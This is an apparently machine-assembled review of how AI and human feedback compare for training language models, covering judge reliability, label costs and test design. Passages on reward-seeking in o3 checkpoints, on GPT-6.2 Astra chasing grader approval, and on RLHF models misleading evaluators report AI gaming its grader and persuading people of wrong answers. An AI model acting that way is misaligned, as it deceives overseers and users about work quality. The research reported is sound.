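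On easy tasks, it may not matter much if human labellers get their answers from an AI model, since Lee and colleagues found that AI labels worked about as well as human ones for short summaries. It matters more when a developer uses human labels to check an AI judge. If the labellers used a model similar to the judge, the check will miss errors the two models share.

People can also make the same mistake because an answer is persuasive. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to check the correctness of a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems.

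People might have caught more of the errors with more time. But paid labellers also work under time pressure, and adding more labellers would not help much if the same wrong answer convinces most of them.

### Judges trained on Reddit votes

For fiction, the largest supply of human judgements is votes on the internet. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from a section of Reddit where people post stories written to a shared prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. These votes are biased. A story posted early has more time to collect votes, and in pairs of stories for the same prompt, the longer one won 65% of the time.

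The team corrected for both timing and length. It kept only pairs in which the winner appeared after the loser, then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

An experiment with a small reward model shows how much the cleaning mattered. The model's accuracy levelled off at 65% on 395,000 pairs that were not corrected for posting time or length. It levelled off at 70% on 1.03 million pairs corrected only for posting time, and the model strongly preferred longer stories. The cleaned set gave better results with less than a twentieth as many pairs as the larger set, because adding more labels with the same length bias did not remove the bias.

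The best reward model trained on the cleaned pairs had 8 billion parameters and agreed with Reddit's voters 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training, scored 73%, and small open models scored between 56% and 60%. Training a judge to explain its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Fein and colleagues then tested the 8-billion-parameter model on the kind of stories it would score if used as a reward. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Readers recruited online preferred the model's best pick 57% of the time and its worst pick 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

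The 78% and 57% figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with the combined verdict of many voters and the second measures agreement with individual readers. If readers split 57 to 41 on every pair, even a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would score 57%. Still, the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. Either the reward model had trouble ranking them or readers saw little difference between them, and in both cases the model's score would not be a strong training signal.

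### When the obvious clues are gone

A judge can score well on many preference tests by spotting factual errors, bad grammar or ignored instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a test meant to remove these clues. Its developers had 20 language models write poems, fiction, advertising copy and other creative texts, then discarded texts with clear faults. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The test contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese.

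Fourteen language models not specially trained as judges, including versions of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, picked the annotators' favourite 53.9% of the time on average. The accuracy of trained reward models varied much more.

| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four that only give a score (average) | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, which reasons first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, which reasons first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
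| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which reasons first | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The success of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, is weak evidence for the developers' claim that reward models need to reason before they can judge subjective quality. The other two reasoning models did far worse, and one of the four models that only give a score reached 62.6% in English, matching the larger of those two. In *LitBench*, reasoning made judges less accurate. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B probably has some other advantage, perhaps in its base model or training data.

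The averages for the score-only models are also uncertain. Two of those models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, although one is a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and the other is a 27-billion-parameter general model. That is very unlikely by chance, so one set of results may be a copying error.

*Beyond Correctness* also reports scores that vary widely between genres. One model scores 18% on Chinese poetry and 62% on role-playing. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the category has only 11 pairs. If so, one different answer would move a score by nine points.

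The pairs may also be noisy. A pair qualified if two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores were at least a point apart. When three people each choose one of two texts, at least two always agree, so the first condition mainly removes ties. The test also did not fully remove length as a clue, because the lengths of the winning English texts varied three times as much as those of the losing ones. Even so, the results make it risky to assume that a reward model that scores well on factual or safety tests can also judge a poem.

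Judges do much better on narrower forms. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, built two judges for Chinese greetings, the sort people send at New Year or to a friend with a new car. The team counted a greeting as good if many users had clicked on it and copied it. The two judges matched these labels 87.6% and 85.5% of the time.

The second judge was lenient, accepting 98% of the good greetings but also about 27% of the bad ones. When the team used it to train a small language model, human experts rated 95% of the model's greetings for popular occasions as excellent, up from 58% before training. So a fallible judge can be good enough for training on a short, familiar form, where most people want much the same thing.

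### Do judges like predictable prose?

The training that makes a model's stories more alike might also make it favor such stories when it acts as a judge, and score other stories lower for being original. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this effect in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, using the versions their developers saved at each stage of training.

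They measured a story's predictability by the probability another language model assigned to each next word or piece of a word. By this measure, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than the original model's, and for Zephyr the drop was about 24%.

The models hardly changed as judges after training. Each version compared 200 pairs of stories from the other model family. When asked which story was better, no trained version favoured the more predictable one by even one percentage point more than the original model did. The study used only ten story prompts, so it could have missed a real shift of up to about five points.

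Training made the judges more sensitive to the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared. It also made their answers to "which story is more creative?" less reliable. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked each judge by pairing stories with copies whose words were in random order. Both original models passed, but every trained version failed when asked which story was more creative. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. The trained versions all passed when asked which story was better.

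The models in both families are small and old, and larger judges may handle the word "creative" well. But developers often put that word in a judge's instructions, and few first check that the judge can still recognise a story when the word is there.

### Learning research taste from citations

Research proposals are another open-ended case. Nobody can say for certain which of two ideas is better until someone has tried both, and even then people may disagree. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use citations in place of preference labels. When one of two papers from the same field and year has many more citations, they treat it as the preferred one.

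The team built 720,341 such pairs from 2.1 million papers. A language model reads the two titles and abstracts, reasons about them and predicts which paper has more citations. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the final test, the model must choose the right paper in both orders to be counted as correct, so random guessing would score 25%.

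Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without the training. The difference is 11 pairs in a test of 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. The trained judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, so what it learned still applied to later papers.

The second step uses the judge as a reward model. Another language model reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares each pair. An idea that beats five of its seven rivals gets a reward of 5/7. After training, the model's ideas usually beat those of the untrained version. But new ideas have no citations, so this result depends on the opinions of a panel of judges.

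The judge may have learned to predict citations without learning taste. In one of the team's examples, it correctly preferred a paper about an optimisation algorithm to one about generating training data, reasoning that algorithms last while data methods change quickly. That is a reasonable way to forecast what researchers will cite, but a poor way to tell which paper had the better idea.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, make a similar criticism. The papers in a pair usually pursue different goals, so a judge can do well by noticing a popular topic or confidently worded results. Their reward model is given only a paper's goal and idea, without the results, and predicts one of five levels of citations per year. It got the level right 48% of the time, against 28% for GPT-5, and was within one level 91% of the time. A popular goal could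 still raise the predicted score, but that would matter less in training, where all the ideas compared share a goal.

Adjustments of this kind can't recover what citations leave out. Researchers also cite papers to say that they are wrong. Papers on a neglected problem get few citations, however important the problem is, because few people work on it. Ideas that failed and never became papers are missing, so a judge trained on citations gets few examples of the mistakes it most needs to prevent. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste by how fast papers gather citations, found that leading models were quite bad at predicting this, and its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of taste.

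### One researcher's taste

A reward model can learn one person's taste instead of a whole field's. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 real requests. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) also rated them. The team then trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings and tested how well it predicted which of two ideas each rater preferred.

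| Rater to predict | Trained on the rater's own ratings | Trained on the other PhD researcher's | Trained on a language model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PhD researcher | 77% | 75% | 54–67% |
| Second PhD researcher | 80% | 75% | 46–62% |

The results illustrate shared bias. A reward model trained on Gemini's ratings predicted Haiku's preferences 91% of the time, and one trained on Haiku's ratings did equally well on Gemini's. But the model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted the second researcher's preferences less accurately than chance. Someone who checked one of these judges against the other would conclude that both were excellent.

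Personal taste mattered less than one would expect from the method's purpose. Replacing a researcher's own ratings with the other researcher's lowered the score by only two to five points, while replacing them with a language model's lowered it by nine to 34. With only two researchers, this could be a coincidence. The language models also followed a detailed scoring scheme, whereas the researchers rated how much they liked each idea, which may account for part of the gap.

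Gu and colleagues also used each reward model to train a small language model to propose ideas. To keep persuasive language from raising the scores, another model rewrote every idea in neutral words before the reward model scored it. The two researchers preferred the ideas from their own trained models to GPT-4.1's in 36 of 60 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 8% of the time, so the benefit to the researchers is plausible but unproven.

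### Predicting what experts would choose

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced safety researcher preferred. If AI systems are to automate safety research, they need to know which projects are worth doing, and mistakes could have serious consequences.

Getting usable labels was difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 research questions, and four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal. At first, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time. By the earlier formula, each researcher would be right about 62% of the time, and a majority vote of five would be right about 72% of the time.

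The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, but agreement reached 68% on comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that an expert would match the label on 77% of the 92 pairs that remained. Experts would do much worse on an ordinary pair of proposals, because these were the clearest cases.

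Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, at 60%, and the others were all within the range that guessing could produce. Even the 60% could be luck, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best score would typically be about 60%. There is some evidence that it wasn't just luck, since Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and there was a similar rise when it scored one proposal at a time.

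Newer models haven't done better. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November and found that two other new models scored near chance.

The models shared some weaknesses. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated confidence by as much as 25 percentage points. They also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the research question closely, even though they, like the researchers, were told not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Asking several models to vote would probably not remove this bias.

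Low agreement between the models and the experts could reflect the experts' mistakes rather than the models'. The experts had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, about six minutes each, before the discussions. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring results instead of opinions. A model designs a series of experiments for one of eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent runs them. The model's score depends on how much compute it needs to match the best human expert on the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt.

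The two tests measure different skills. *TasteVal* gives the model a problem, and the model can see from each experiment whether it is making progress. *TASTE* tests whether the model can judge which problem is worth working on before anyone has tried. Models seem to be much better at the first skill, and a developer needs no learned judge of taste for it because the experiments provide the feedback.

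### Learning to please the grader

A judge's weaknesses matter more once a model trains against it. The model may pick up bad habits, and it may also learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) examines whether training has this second effect, which is normally hard to detect because the grader is supposed to reward what users want.

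A team from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favored.

A model that has learned to produce what its judge rates highly treats the judge's bias toward long answers or confident wording as one more criterion to meet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects something similar in a released model, GPT-6.2 Astra. He writes that it seems very good at "going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, and he doesn't trace it to how OpenAI trained the model.

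More labels from the same judge would reinforce the habit. Human labels would help where people can see that the work is poor, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators often couldn't.

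## What does the feedback cost under each method?

A human judgement cost less than a cent in the first RLHF experiments. For today's language models, it costs from one dollar to more than ten, while a model's judgement usually costs less than a cent. Replacing people with a learned metric can therefore save a lot of money if the metric stays accurate for a long time. It saves less when the tasks keep changing, because people have to keep checking and correcting the metric.

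### The price of one judgement

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work. At the US minimum wage, that came to about $36, or 0.7 cents per label. Training an agent on an Atari game took about a day on a rented machine and cost another $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a person and $0.06 with GPT-4. They calculated the human price at 11 cents per 50 words, for 304 words of text. Lambert now estimates that a human label costs from $1 to more than $10, and an AI label less than $0.01.

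Human feedback has become more expensive mainly because the judgements have become harder. At Lee and colleagues' rate, comparing two 2,000-word answers would cost $8.80. Expertise also raises the price, since a six-minute comparison by an expert who earns $100 an hour costs $10. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, and that buyers have to book work on mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

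Easy labels are still cheap. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, people recruited through the website Prolific labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each. At the study's pay rate of £9 (about $12) an hour, 8.3 cents pays for about 25 seconds of work. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

But AI labels don't always cost less than a cent. Lambert's example of a frontier judge is GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, and many newer judges reason at length before they answer. Lee and colleagues estimated six cents per label, assuming that GPT-4 wrote only 61 tokens (words or parts of words) per comparison. At 2,000 tokens per comparison, the label would have cost 29 cents. Tokens have become much cheaper since then, but long reasoning offsets some of that saving.

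### When a cheap label is a bad bargain

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the cost of human and AI labels for training a chat model at the Chinese company Tencent. Each prompt had nine replies, which make 36 possible pairs. Having three people judge one pair cost ¥6.3, or about 90 US cents, while GPT-3.5 could label all nine replies for ¥0.32, or about four cents. The paper puts the human cost at about ¥150 per prompt, although 36 pairs at ¥6.3 would come to ¥227. By either figure, human labels cost several hundred times as much as AI labels.

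After training on the AI labels, human evaluators preferred the model's replies more often in comparisons, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. GPT-3.5 had favoured detailed, well-presented replies and often overlooked wrong answers. It agreed with people about 56% of the time on maths questions and 48% on multiple-choice questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The team then gave GPT-3.5 the correct answers and had it check each reply against them before judging anything else. This raised its accuracy to 80% on maths and 82% on multiple-choice questions, and the cost per prompt to only ¥0.35. With these labels and some extra training on harmful prompts, the satisfaction rate ended 2.08% higher than before reinforcement learning.

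Open-ended tasks have no correct answers to supply. The new procedure did not change how often GPT-3.5 agreed with people, which stayed at 78% on open questions and 57% on a mixed group of tasks that included summarising. A developer who wants better labels for such tasks may have to pay for a better judge or for people.

### What the main experiments would cost now

The table estimates what the feedback in several experiments would cost at 2026 prices. It uses 8.3 cents for a quick look at clips, pictures or robot positions, and $1 to $10 for comparing language model replies. The 8.3-cent price is probably too high for the 2017 clips, which people compared in three to five seconds. For DeepMind's simulated house, the estimate assumes that raters watched all 30,000 hours of footage once at $12 an hour. Where a program or model answered in place of people, the table gives the price of human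 answers, except in the last row, which tested AI labels.

| Method and task | Judgements | Who answered | Estimated cost in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, simulated robots (Christiano and colleagues) | 700 preference labels per task | Real people: contractors, and an author for two tasks | $58 | Close to training on the true reward |
| RLHF, Atari (Christiano and colleagues) | 5,500 preference labels per game | Real people: contractors | $460 | Good on some games, poor on others |
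| RLHF, simulated house (DeepMind) | 5.1 million marks | Real people: raters | $360,000 | 89% success in live tests |
| Offline RLHF, language model (Asghari and colleagues) | 200,000 preference labels | Simulated: a Gemini-based model | $200,000 to $2 million | The standard for comparison |
| Online RLHF, language model (Asghari and colleagues) | Under 20,000 preference labels | Simulated: the same model | Under $20,000 to $200,000 | Matched the offline method |
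| QDHF, robot arm (Ding and colleagues) | 1,000 similarity judgements | Simulated: a program | $83 | Found nearly as much as a search with the true descriptor |
| QDHF, images (Ding and colleagues) | 10,000 similarity judgements per search | Simulated: DreamSim | $830 per search | More varied pictures, which people usually preferred |
| AI feedback, chat (Li and colleagues) | Up to 666,000 preference labels | GPT-3.5 | Under $6,700 | Preferred more often, satisfactory less often |

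Rows for different tasks can't be ranked against each other because judging whether a robot is walking is much easier than judging whether a long answer is sound. The QDHF searches also relied on a ready-made quality score, which their feedback totals don't include. Only the offline and online RLHF rows compare methods on the same task with the same judge.

### Paying for a tenth of the labels

If people had supplied the labels in Asghari and colleagues' experiments, reducing the number needed from 200,000 to 20,000 would have saved about $180,000 at $1 per label, or $1.8 million at $10 per label.

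The online method uses fewer labels, apparently without requiring the model to write many more replies. For each label, the model writes 16 replies to the labelled prompt and 16 to another prompt used only for training, which makes 640,000 replies for 20,000 labels. The offline method needs two replies for each label and two more for training, or 800,000 replies for 200,000 labels. This comparison is rough because the total amount of computing also depends on the training steps and the reward model.

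The full tenfold saving might be harder to get with human labellers. Lambert describes a typical contract in which labels arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, whereas the online method updates the model after every 64 labels. Weekly deliveries would be closer to what Asghari and colleagues call periodic RLHF, which means collecting a large batch of labels, retraining the model and then collecting another batch. Their experiments used batches of 25,600 labels. They note that periodic RLHF improves on offline training, and that smaller batches improve it more. A developer with weekly deliveries would therefore probably get only part of the saving. To get all of it, the developer would need labellers on call throughout training, and would probably have to pay them while they waited.

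### Two million answers from one dataset

Ding and colleagues ran image searches for 200 prompts and list 10,000 similarity judgements among their settings. If they used that many for each prompt, the total was two million. Getting these judgements from people would have cost about $166,000 at 8.3 cents each, or $2 million at $1 each.

DreamSim made the judgements instead. People had cast about 140,000 votes on the picture sets it was trained on. They disagreed about the roughly 80,000 sets that Fu and colleagues discarded, so each of those must have received at least two votes. The full dataset therefore needed at least 300,000 votes, which would cost about $25,000 at 8.3 cents each.

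At these prices, a model like DreamSim would pay for itself after 30 prompts, because 30 searches with human judges would need 300,000 votes, as many as building the model. For a single prompt, paying people for 10,000 votes would be far cheaper. Ding and colleagues did not have to pay for the votes, because Fu and colleagues had already collected them.

Checking the results with people was also cheap. The user study paid one cent for each of its 10,000 evaluations, or $100 in total. That is very low, equal to $3.60 an hour if each evaluation took ten seconds. At 8.3 cents each, the evaluations would have cost $830, still a small fraction of the price of two million human judgements.

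### When a learned metric pays for itself

A learned metric saves money when its initial labels, later human checks and running costs add up to less than having people judge everything. With p as the price of a human judgement and m as the price of one by the metric, the condition is

p(n + c) + mN < pN,

where n is the number of initial labels, c is the number of labels for later checks and N is the number of judgements that training or search requires.

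Suppose a human judgement costs $1, a judgement from the metric costs one cent, and the developer buys 20,000 initial human labels and 2,000 more for checks. The metric starts to save money after about 22,000 judgements. A million judgements cost $32,000 with the metric, including the human labels, and $1 million with people alone.

The condition applies equally to RLHF's reward model and to a diversity metric. It also assumes that the metric's judgements are as useful as people's, but Li and colleagues' first set of AI labels was less useful than human labels.

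A narrow task that needs many judgements meets the condition easily. *ARM* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) trained a two-armed robot to take a towel from a pile, fold it and put it in a box. Annotators usually mark where each stage of such a task begins and ends, and one person could do this for 100 samples in an eight-hour shift. One person could label 250 when they only had to say whether the robot was making progress, going backwards or doing neither. At $12 an hour, this cuts the price per sample from 96 cents to 38 cents.

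The team then trained a reward model on these simpler labels. The model could label more than 400,000 samples in eight hours on one graphics card, which would take a person 1,600 shifts. The robot succeeded 99.4% of the time when the model's labels determined which recorded actions it learned from most, compared with 62.1% when it imitated all the recordings equally. The reward model only has to work for one towel-folding job, so its initial labels should stay useful as long as the job stays the same.

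### Why changing tasks need more checks

Checking a metric on a single task is cheap. If the metric agrees with people about 80% of the time, a random sample of about 250 labels is enough to measure that rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The labels would cost $250 at $1 each, or $2,500 at $10 each.

An average over many kinds of task can hide a metric's failure on one of them, so a developer may need a separate sample for each kind of task. With 20 kinds, each round of checks takes 5,000 labels, or $50,000 at $10 per label. Four rounds cost as much as 20,000 initial labels. If the metric fails on one kind of task, the developer also has to pay for new training labels.

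In an open-ended search, the metric may stop being useful before it repays these costs. Suppose refitting it takes 5,000 human labels for each new kind of solution, but the search needs only 4,000 judgements before it moves on to another kind. Having people make those judgements directly would be cheaper. A metric that generalises to new kinds of solution would avoid much of this cost, so generalisation can matter more than the price of the first labels.

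Developers can get more from human labels by using them to check the AI labels most likely to be wrong. When Xu and colleagues did this, each human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as checking labels at random did for conversation, and 5.3 times as much for summaries. The method also made a cheaper AI judge nearly as useful as an expensive one. At first, GPT-4o mini's labels were less accurate than GPT-4o's by 2.6 points for conversation and 5.6 points for summaries. Once people had labelled 10% of the pairs, the gap was 0.4 points for conversation, and GPT-4o mini was slightly ahead for summaries.

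These doubtful cases can't replace the random sample, though. They contain far more mistakes than the rest of the data, so they would make the metric look worse than it is. They would also leave out any mistake that the system doesn't flag as doubtful, such as a preference for long answers that affects all its labels. A developer needs some human labels to correct the metric and others, chosen at random, to measure its accuracy.

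Buying both human and AI labels for everything does not necessarily help either. When Lee and colleagues combined the two, raters preferred the resulting model to one trained on human labels alone only 48% of the time.

### Costs that the label price leaves out

Lee and colleagues' estimates leave out the costs of training the raters and setting up the AI judge. These can be large. In Lambert's example of a contract for about $500,000, part of the first weeks goes to agreeing on what good labels look like, and buyers can expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. At $10 per label, the contract buys 50,000 labels. If a fifth are unusable, each usable label costs $12.50.

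Buyers can also waste good labels if their training system isn't ready when a batch arrives, because the labels may go stale before anyone can use them. Lambert thinks companies likely spend millions of dollars on preference data they never use in their final models. He also describes vendors that didn't deliver the agreed data until customers threatened legal or financial action.

Rubrics move some of the cost from judging replies to writing criteria. If an expert who earns $100 an hour spends 15 minutes writing a rubric for each prompt, 10,000 prompts cost $250,000. The same rubric can be used to score any number of replies to its prompt, so at 16 replies per prompt the writing costs about $1.56 per reply. A language model can write rubrics for much less, but people may still need to check that the rubrics reward the right things.

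Failed runs could be especially expensive for online RLHF. Asghari and colleagues developed all their methods through trial and error, but their labels were simulated, so a failed attempt used computing time and no human work. With human labelers paid $1 per label, each attempt that used 20,000 new labels would cost $20,000, and ten attempts would cost $200,000, the same as the 200,000 offline labels. A developer can reuse offline labels in every attempt because they all concern replies from the same starting model. Labels from a failed online run concern replies from a model the developer has abandoned, so they may be less useful in the next attempt.

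## What experiment would decide between the methods?

No study has compared RLHF with a learned diversity metric on the same task, with the same amount of human work and the same judges. Many of the most label-efficient results also rely on simulated feedback, and sometimes the same model supplies the labels and scores the outcome. An experiment that avoids these problems is affordable for short tasks, but judging the results quickly gets more expensive as tasks get longer.

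### The closest comparison so far

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Koussios, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a pretrained judge directly with training on preference labels. The judge is a vision-language model that gives more reward the more closely an image of the scene matches a sentence describing the goal, such as "pole vertically upright on top of the cart".

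These rewards are noisy. Structure-aware fine-tuning (SAFT) makes them more consistent by training the model on simple facts about the task. When a cart has to balance a pole, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left is as good as one leaning 15 degrees to the right, so SAFT trains the model to give an image and its mirror image the same reward. It also trains the model to give an upside-down image a different reward. When a car has to climb a hill, SAFT trains the model to change the reward in proportion to the car's position and speed.

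The team then trained the same small part of the same starting model on preference labels instead, and counted how many labels it needed to match SAFT.

| Task | Preference labels saved | Value at 8.3 cents each | Training time without and with SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 5,608 | $465 | 2 hours, 4 hours |
| Drive a car up a hill | 670 | $56 | 1 hour, 2 hours |
| Move a robot arm to a target | 13,516 | $1,120 | 10 hours, 22 hours |
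| Turn a cube in a robot hand | 8,755 | $730 | 29 hours, 63 hours |

The counts probably exaggerate the saving. A program answered every question by comparing two successive moments, which a person could hardly tell apart. Christiano and colleagues had already found that single frames require many more comparisons than short clips. The researchers also chose the rules by hand for each task, and the table doesn't count that work. An engineer paid $100 an hour would use up the $56 saved on the hill task in 34 minutes.

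A bigger problem for open-ended tasks is that the starting model had already been trained on the true reward. Koussios and colleagues did this deliberately to get a judge that was useful but flawed. SAFT itself never used the true reward. Without this preparation, the judge still worked for training on the pole task, but only with SAFT. SAFT can't repair a judge that can't interpret the scene at all. Equally useful rules are also hard to find for stories. Renaming the seal shouldn't change a story's score, but that rule wouldn't help a model recognise a good plot.

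### A fair test

The study's basic design is good. Both methods start from the same model, work on the same tasks and adjust the same parameters, and the result is measured in human answers saved. A test for open-ended work could keep that design but use real people.

Suppose the task is to write 16 stories for any given prompt. Every method starts from the same language model and the same training prompts. The task has three versions, with stories of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 words, and there are three budgets, of 20, 200 and 2,000 hours of human work. The budgets are tenfold apart because methods can differ in how fast they improve as well as in how well they perform at first. Asghari and colleagues plot their results on a logarithmic scale because such differences are hard to see on a linear one.

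If people read 250 words a minute, 200 hours buys very different numbers of judgements:

| Story length | Preference labels (two stories each) | Similarity judgements (three stories each) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| 2,000 words | 750 | 500 |
| 20,000 words | 75 | 50 |

Similarity judgements therefore don't save much effort over preference labels when the items are long. Enough labels of either kind would be hard to collect for 20,000-word stories. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. For the longest stories, a reward model or diversity metric would need to generalise from shorter ones or from pretraining.

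The experiment should compare the methods twice, once with equal human hours and once with equal money. The first comparison would show which method makes the best use of scarce human attention, and the second would show what a developer should buy, since $20,000 pays for 20,000 human labels at $1 each or two million model judgements at one cent each. Both budgets should include the time people spend writing rubrics, choosing rules and labelling for failed attempts, and the money budget should also cover computing.

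People who supplied no training labels would then judge the stories without knowing which method produced them. To judge quality, they would compare one randomly chosen story from each method. To judge variety, they would see all 16 stories and count those that are good enough to keep and different from the rest. Reporting the two scores separately would show when a method produces varied but dull stories, or good stories that are nearly identical.

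Later outcomes would be a useful check on the raters' opinions. For a serial story, researchers could record how many readers come back for the next chapter. For software, they could count the faults users report in the first month, and for research proposals, they could run some of the experiments.

### What each method would have to show

| Method | What people do | Result in its favour | Result against it |
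|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Compare stories from the starting model | Matches online RLHF once waiting time and failed runs are included | Falls further behind as the budget grows |
| Online RLHF | Compare stories from the current model, in small batches | Needs about a tenth of the labels, according to fresh raters | Most of the saving disappears with real labellers |
| Diversity metric learned from people | Judge similarity, and compare stories to train a quality score | Produces more distinct, good stories per hour of human work | A simple filter gives RLHF's stories as much variety |
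| Pretrained judge | Write and check the criteria | Raters like its stories as much as those from RLHF, at a lower cost | Its own scores rise while raters' opinions fall |
| Mix | Label doubtful pairs and a random sample, and judge similarity | Beats every other method at the same cost | Does no better than the pretrained judge alone |

The simple filter in the third row would take a few hundred stories from the RLHF model, discard the weak ones, and keep 16 that a pretrained embedding model places far apart. Ding and colleagues' picture experiment had no such control.

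The experiment would be most informative if the curves crossed. Online RLHF might win with 200-word stories but lose to the pretrained judge with 20,000-word ones, where people can supply few labels. That would support using RLHF for short work and count against the claim that it scales to long tasks. If RLHF won at every length, it would be hard to argue that long tasks need a different method. If the pretrained judge also got worse with length, the mix might be the only method that still worked well for long stories.

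The curves could also cross as the budget grows. If the diversity metric led at 20 hours of human work and RLHF led at 2,000, the metric would be more label-efficient, but RLHF would gain more from extra labels.

### How many comparisons are enough?

If two methods are equally good, each should win about 50% of the comparisons between them. Suppose one really wins 55%. The usual standard is to accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal methods, and to want an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The number of comparisons needed is then

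n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the methods are equal, the measured win rate over 780 comparisons will usually fall between 46.5% and 53.5%. A method with a true win rate of 55% will score above 53.5% about four times in five.

The number of comparisons needed rises quickly for smaller differences, from about 194 to detect a 60% win rate to about 4,900 to detect 52%. With 60 comparisons, as in Gu and colleagues' test of research ideas, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true win rate is about 68% or more.

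The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. Ten raters who compare the same two stories provide less information than ten raters who each compare a different pair. If each prompt gets ten answers, and answers about the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 1.9 times as many comparisons, or about 1,500. Draws also increase the number needed.

Researchers would need several training runs of each method, with the comparisons spread across them. With one run per method, even a very large number of comparisons would show only that one trained model is better than another, and the better model might have come from a lucky run.

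Reading the stories for 780 comparisons would take about 21 hours if each story were 200 words long, 208 hours at 2,000 words and 2,080 hours at 20,000. At $12 an hour, reading the 20,000-word stories would cost about $25,000 for one pair of methods at one budget. Comparing all five methods with one another would take ten such tests. A cheaper plan would compare the other four only with offline RLHF and, at the longest length, look only for large differences.

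### A test bed that already exists

Researchers could start with Minecraft instead of building a test from nothing. *BEDD*, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), turns the 2022 BASALT contest into a benchmark with the same four tasks, including the waterfall and the village house. It contains 361 hours of recordings of people doing the tasks and 3,049 human comparisons of 17 players, including 13 contest entries, a random agent and two human experts. A new agent can compete against recordings of these players. The rules require agents to work from the screen image alone, in unmodified worlds, and people to do the final judging.

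The judges also answered specific questions, such as which player seemed more human or did less harm to the village. These answers can explain an overall result. For example, GoUp, the winning entry, made waterfalls almost as reliably as the human experts but did poorly at choosing a location and taking the picture.

Judging for the benchmark cost Milani and colleagues $14,849, or $4.87 per comparison, and a comparison took 5.12 minutes on average. At those rates, 780 comparisons would cost about $3,800 and take 67 hours. For houses, where 44% of comparisons were draws, getting 780 clear choices would take about 1,390 comparisons and cost $6,800.

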